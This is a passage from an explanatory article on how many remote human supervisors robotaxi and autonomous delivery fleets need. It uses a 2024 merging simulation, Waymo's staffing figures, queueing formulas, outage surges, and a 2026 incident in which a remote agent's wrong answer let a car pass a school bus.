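*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) replaced the ring with a simulation of interstates in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. It used road-sensor data to reconstruct the traffic of August 1, 2018, at 1,097 merge points, and assumed that 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles drove themselves. The table shows the largest number of supervisors that Los Angeles County needed at any moment when 75% of vehicles drove themselves.

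| Supervision | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|
| One for each self-driving car | 15,329 |
| Every merge | 82 |
| Only merges with a possible conflict | 67 |
| The same, with cooperating cars | 38 |

In every scenario, cooperating cars needed over 99% fewer operators than an arrangement with one person per car. But nearly all of that reduction comes from supervising only merges, which cuts the number of operators from 15,329 to 82, or by 99.5%, even without the takeover rule or cooperation. The simulation leaves out construction zones, lane changes and everything else that might require help, so it doesn't show that one person could supervise 400 robotaxis.

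Cooperation matters more for reliability. With teams of equal size, it improved reliability by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude cuts the share of unanswered requests to a tenth. The gain was 1 order of magnitude when 25% of vehicles drove themselves, 4 at 50% and 6 at 75%, so early fleets would benefit least. These figures are in some doubt because the paper defines μ as the average time per task, but the formula needs the number of tasks completed per unit of time. The results stand if this is only a slip in the text, but not if the team used that definition in its calculations.

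### Remote staff in 2026

Both studies predate the large robotaxi fleets now in service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars, typically within seconds, and are then free to help any other car. They don't watch the cars continuously or take over the driving, so the ratio is for a lighter job than the one in the merging studies.

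Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 11 seconds per mile. The real figure must be lower, because agents who were always busy could not answer promptly.

To use the Erlang formula, an outsider would also need the rate of requests, which no company publishes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. Older press reports, cited by Hickert and colleagues, say that the robotaxi company Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At that rate, 11 seconds per mile would allow roughly 26 to 53 seconds per request.

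Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so the number of requests overstates the agents' work. It also wrote that each agent can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. A formula that treats the 70 agents as interchangeable would therefore underestimate how often a car has to wait.

### When cars and requests bunch together

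The derivation for the ring road assumes that each car is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring. If traffic regularly backs up before a ramp, a human-driven car might spend 30% of its time in the last tenth of the ring before the merge point. Its chance of being within reach would then be 0.3 instead of 0.1. Hickert and colleagues exclude this kind of congestion. They also acknowledge that merging cars may wait at the end of the ramp instead of being spread evenly along it.

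Uneven traffic can also reduce the need for supervisors. In another version of the model, human drivers bunch up behind the cooperating cars, so those cars can hold back more of them. With d = 0.1 and S = 5, cooperation cuts each human-driven car's chance of triggering supervision by about 44%, compared with 22% when positions are uniform.

Requests that arrive together are a more serious problem. In the San Francisco power outage described earlier, many of Waymo's cars requested help at dark traffic signals at the same time. Waymo told California regulators that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that a car making such a request waits until an agent answers. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

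A short surge in requests can largely determine the long-run share that arrive when no supervisor is free. Suppose the delivery company has 7 remote supervisors, and an outage multiplies its request rate by ten during 1% of its operating hours. In those hours, the share is about 67%. Over the whole year it is about 6.5%, whereas putting the year's average request rate into the formula gives 0.5%.

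If requests can wait, they form a queue instead of going unanswered, but a waiting car may block others and cause new requests. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

Besides adding staff, a company can reduce the demand on its supervisors. Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact an agent, its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. The delivery company could stop sending out robots when most of its supervisors are busy.

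### From an unanswered request to a collision

The Erlang formula counts a request as handled once a supervisor is free to take it, even if the supervisor then gives a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports no crash or injuries. The car had already stopped correctly, so the agent's answer made things worse.

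If a connected supervisor gives the wrong response with probability q, the share of requests that don't get the right help is

B + (1 − B)q.

With 7 supervisors and q = 1%, this is about 1.3%. Hiring more supervisors can't bring it below 1%. Hickert and colleagues calculate that 45 supervisors could cover 99.9999% of requests when 30% of vehicles are cooperating self-driving cars, but that figure measures only availability. Supervisors may also have too little time to take over. A review cited in the 2024 study found that more than 80% of average takeover times were under 5 seconds, the limit used in the simulation, but individual drivers can be much slower than the average.

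Real robotaxis also have to recognize that they need help. In the merging model, the rule calls a supervisor whenever two cars could meet. A robotaxi that mistakes a school bus for an ordinary bus may not request help, and supervisors who rarely see failures may not notice one they weren't asked about.

However, an unanswered request usually doesn't lead to a crash. The takeover rule treats every car as if it might accelerate as hard as possible, so most of the conflicts it flags would never happen. Aurora says its trucks are designed to pull over safely if nobody responds. But stopping can also cause problems. San Francisco reported three events during the outage in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response.

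To turn the share of unanswered requests into a collision rate, the delivery company needs a bound on the chance that an unanswered request ends in a collision. With 7 supervisors and normal demand, about one request every five hours goes unanswered. If 3,000 independent unanswered requests passed without a collision, the zero-failure bound on that chance would be 1 in 1,000. Collisions after unanswered requests would then happen at most about twice in 10,000 hours. Collecting the 3,000 cases would take about 20 months of continuous operation. If its simulation is accurate enough, the company could get an answer sooner by simulating answered requests without the supervisor, as Waymo did with its disengagements.
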